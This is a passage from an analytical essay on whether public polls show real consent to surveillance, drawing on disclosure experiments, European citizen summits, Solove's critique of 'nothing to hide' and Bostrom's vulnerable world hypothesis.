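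A real alternative to monitoring is hard to provide. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* reproduces the EU drafters' explanation that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment", and that consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free. A driver can avoid plate readers only by not driving. A chatbot user has more choice, although rival companies may scan conversations too.

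Polls also narrow the public's alternatives by asking people to choose between cameras and no cameras. *Beyond the security paradox* (Pavone et al., 2017) reports on 12 day-long "citizen summits" that an EU project called SurPRISE held in nine countries in early 2014. About 1,800 people discussed smart cameras, phone tracking and the inspection of internet traffic. Of the participants, 69% wanted governments to prioritize security measures that don't involve surveillance.

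In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2007) recounts that several airlines gave passenger records to federal agencies after the attacks of September 2001, in breach of their own privacy policies. Passengers had given their details to catch a flight, but the agencies used them for a new, protective purpose, the study of airline security. Passengers sued Northwest Airlines, and the court rejected their contract claim, partly because they had not alleged that they relied on the policy.

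Monitoring in public places can hardly meet the last condition, because if a resident changes her mind about the cameras, they still photograph her car until a council or a court stops them. Participants at the summits made a more modest request for notice that an investigation had involved them and a right to have their data deleted when it ended. They also wanted limits on what the monitoring could be used for, so their criteria resemble the four conditions, though the participants were not a representative sample and had read briefing material beforehand.

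The conditions are demanding but can be met. For example, Australians chose whether to install the COVIDSafe app, knew it was for tracing infections, and could delete it, and a law made it a crime to use the data for anything else.

### A disclosure test

A survey experiment can test the first condition, knowledge, by giving everyone the protective description and telling a random half about the likely second uses as well. If support holds up in that half, it didn't depend on ignorance of those uses. If it falls sharply, the original poll measured support for a different system from the one people would get.

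The word "likely" needs limits, or a critic could get the result they want from any test by describing a police state. A reasonable rule would be to disclose the uses that existing law allows and the ways officials have already used similar systems. In Singapore this would have included police requests for tracing data, and in the United States it would include officers looking up people they know.

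Karpa and Rochlitz's experiment in Russia comes close to such a test. The example of a punished protester lowered approval of their digital platform from 70.1% to 45.9%. If the example turned no opponents into supporters, the share of the original approval that survived is

45.9 ÷ 70.1 ≈ 65%

So about a third of the approval depended on not having protesters in mind, and the majority disappeared.

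But 59.6% of people who heard about both a protester and a vandal approved, which is 85% of the original level and still a majority. The platform would punish both kinds of people, so this fuller description is arguably the fairer one, and a defender could say that most Russians would back the platform knowing that it could be used against protesters. However, if nine in ten of the people punished were protesters, giving one example of each would mislead in the government's favour. Some of this approval may also have been caution, since interviewers telephoned people at a time when criticising the state was dangerous. Even if approval clearly survived the fuller description, that would show only that people knew what they were approving. Russians could not have opted out of such a platform and had little prospect of voting it away.

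A longer test would give people time to think. Dibb's *Trading our privacy to protect security* describes the two British summits, where 200 people in Birmingham read a balanced magazine, watched films and discussed smart cameras and internet inspection. At the start, nine in ten supported using digital technologies to protect national security. By the end, three in ten were more negative than before, and the share concerned about their privacy had risen from about a third to over two thirds. Nearly half said their views had changed, so some may have become more favourable. Dibb does not give the share who still supported the technologies at the end, which is the figure needed for this test. There was also no comparison group, so discussion with other participants may have changed minds as much as the facts did.

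### Whose consent counts

An informed majority may still consist mostly of people whom the system rarely watches. Suppose a city of 100,000 puts its cameras in one district, where 10,000 people live. Of the people elsewhere, 75% approve, and of the people in the district, 30%. Approval across the city is

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 30% = 70.5%

The city can announce that seven in ten residents support the cameras, even though seven in ten people in the monitored district do not. If the cameras record people in the district ten times as often as other residents, and each answer is weighted by how often the cameras record that person, approval falls from 70.5% to about 51%. This would be a bad voting system, because people could gain votes by committing crimes on camera. But it shows how much of the 70.5% comes from people with little at stake.

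The people most exposed to monitoring can have good reasons to refuse it. *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (Conrey and Haney, 2024) reviews evidence that facial recognition and predictive policing can perpetuate racial bias, and that people who fear becoming targets may avoid hospitals, banks and schools. In the pandemic surveys, poorer people and Black Americans were less willing to give up rights.

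In surveys of 131 students and 299 American adults, Conrey and Haney found that people who used more consumer products that involve surveillance were more accepting of police surveillance. These are correlations in small samples. One possible reason is that people who are used to a camera on their own door think of police cameras in the same way, even when the police would mostly be watching somebody else's street.

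When Solove invited blog readers to respond to the claim "I've got nothing to hide", one took it to mean "I don't care what happens, so long as it doesn't happen to me". That is unfair to people who sincerely believe that nobody innocent will suffer, but it identifies the problem with adding up such answers, which is that each person can waive only her own privacy. A majority can at most authorise the monitoring of a minority politically, through a vote or a law, and that needs a defence other than individual consent.

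### What defenders can reply

Every description of a camera frames it, so a protective description is not at fault for framing alone, but it is at fault if it leaves out the risks. A surgeon who offers to "remove the tumour" also frames the operation, and the patient's consent is valid because the surgeon goes on to explain the risks. The same standard applies to critics of monitoring. A resident who opposes cameras because a leaflet wrongly told her that they film inside homes is also badly informed.

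The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in medicine, a patient's refusal often stands even when it rests on a misunderstanding, but uninformed consent does not authorise treatment. This distinction is difficult to extend to cameras because a patient's refusal mainly affects the patient, while a city's refusal may make a kidnapped child harder to find.

The claim of a protective purpose may also be true. If plate readers help to bring abducted children home, that is a reason to have them, perhaps a decisive one, but it doesn't show that the public consented. In medical ethics, the need for consent can be overridden when other people are in severe danger. A health authority that isolates a contagious patient on these grounds doesn't claim that the patient agreed. A police department that justifies plate readers by the danger to children should likewise argue that the danger is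 severe, that the cameras reduce it and that the limits on them are adequate, none of which a poll can establish.

Representative government does not need each person's consent either. Governments set speed limits without asking each driver to agree. European rules on police data work in the same way. According to *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on those rules, police use of personal data must be necessary, proportionate and lawful, and the role of consent remains unclear.

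This reply is correct, but it abandons the original argument. The authority now comes from a law instead of a favourable poll, and lawmakers can meet versions of the four conditions. They have to know the uses, be free to vote no, write down the scope and be able to repeal the law. France's 2023 law on Olympic cameras came fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the American bulk collection of phone records did not. Police surveillance often never reaches a legislature, and Conrey and Haney note that police mostly adopt its tools without public input.

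Legislatures can also neglect a minority, so the people most watched need rights that a majority cannot vote away.

### Whether people trade liberty for security

Talk of public acceptance often assumes that people give up some privacy in return for more security. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method* explains that, on this view, citizens accept a technology if they believe its security benefits outweigh its privacy risks. The threshold model has the same form, since it compares the danger that monitoring removes with the value of a liberty.

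In 2012 Vincenzo Pavone and Sara Degli Esposti checked this assumption against focus groups and survey data from an earlier project, PRISE. They found that people who trusted political institutions thought surveillance technologies made them safer without reducing their privacy. People who worried about the government's intentions thought they lost privacy and gained no safety. Neither group seemed to be trading privacy for safety.

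In the threshold model, this would mean that trust raises *e*, the share of the danger that people expect monitoring to remove, and lowers how much they expect to lose from it. Krueger and colleagues' American survey fits this, because few respondents thought that a measure both reduced terrorism and violated privacy. A citizen who believes that monitoring does not reduce her privacy has not consented to give up privacy for safety. If she is wrong, her support is based on a mistake that disclosure might correct.

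Some people do seem to accept some loss of privacy. CORDIS's *Tools to reconcile European attitudes towards security and surveillance technologies*, on the EU's website for research results, reports an early finding from the PRISMS project that Europeans believed they had to give up some privacy to stay secure. At the 2014 summits, 59% of participants wanted routine use of the technologies for national security, and 67% were concerned that such technologies were eroding their privacy. These shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of participants held both views.

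SurPRISE's own report, CORDIS's *Final publishable summary report*, concludes that the trade-off model greatly oversimplifies and is unsuitable for making policy. The oversimplification is well documented, but a policymaker who dropped the model entirely would misread at least a quarter of the people at SurPRISE's events. Policy also has to account for trust. Using the same nine-country data, Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb found in *What's in it for us?* that support varied with people's views of the security agency as well as with how it used their data.

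Solove asks what people leave out when they weigh privacy against security. In the strongest version of the "nothing to hide" argument, everyone has secrets, but a programme such as the NSA's reveals a few harmless facts to a few officials, or only to their computers, and the value of stopping terrorism far outweighs this small loss of privacy. The American judge Richard Posner argued that the computers' part does not harm privacy, because a machine that sifts data is not sentient and keeps people from seeing most of it.

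Solove replies that this treats privacy as the hiding of discreditable facts, when monitoring can cause other harms:

- aggregation, in which many dull facts add up to a revealing one, as calls to a clinic, a lawyer and an estate agent might
- exclusion, in which people can't find out what the records contain or correct mistakes
- secondary use, which is Solove's term for function creep

All three can happen to people with nothing to hide, and a computer can cause them without anyone reading the data. Solove also argues that privacy benefits society as a whole, because people who fear being watched keep unpopular opinions to themselves and others never hear them. Weighing one person's comfort against everyone's safety is therefore misleading.

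Solove's essay shows that the "nothing to hide" argument leaves out real harms, but not that these harms outweigh the benefits. Solove admits that it is hard to produce concrete evidence of people being deterred from speaking. The essay also distinguishes denying that a programme harms privacy from accepting the harm because the benefits are greater. Only someone who accepts the harm has agreed to bear it.

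### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A large enough danger might justify monitoring that nobody consented to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-developed argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. Governments there could not have kept the method secret or removed the materials from every home.

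Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly face devastation unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

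Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and monitoring stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be lost, so monitoring would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom illustrates such monitoring with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to a "freedom officer", who can dispatch the police. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

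The case for building such a system holds only if the dangerous technology exists, individuals can easily use it, and neither restricting information and materials nor threatening punishment works. The warning also has to be too short to build the system afterwards, which is why Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and presents it as a reason for more surveillance that other reasons could outweigh. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* calls the Panopticon dystopian and describes it as Bostrom's only defence against a global catastrophe. Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

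The Panopticon would fail most of the conditions of consent. People could not take off the tag, except in places with enough other sensors. Governments might be unable to explain the danger, because the explanation could teach people how to cause it. A country that refused to join because it valued privacy would be, in Bostrom's words, "a delinquent member of the international community". Bostrom claims that people would probably support the system after a few cities had been destroyed, not that they would have consented to it. He thinks they would then probably support even the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

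The argument also does little to justify ordinary monitoring. It supports the ability to stop, with near-perfect reliability, acts that nearly everybody condemns, and roadside cameras and message scanning don't come close to providing that. Bostrom's suggested first steps are much narrower, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials. A scientist can know about such checks before taking the job, so accepting these measures could come much closer to consent.

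Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals that are also objections to them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that technologies are not like balls drawn at random from an urn. Researchers could map which inventions lead to which others and identify the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. This might reduce the need for surveillance, but the map would also help the people it was meant to stop.

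Ćirković also argues that oppression creates some of the people who want to destroy the world, so expanded surveillance could increase their number. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates this effect but isn't evidence of its size. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect would be modest. Nobody knows whether a black ball would need one destructive person or thousands, so Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same logic, doubling it would add a similar amount.

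The greater danger probably comes from whoever controls the system. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against Bostrom's case for stronger states, accepts that his case is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely each catastrophe is, and nobody has good estimates for either.

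An unused system would carry this danger too, because function creep takes little effort once a system exists. As a safeguard, Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and releasing only the information each decision needs. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work in practice.
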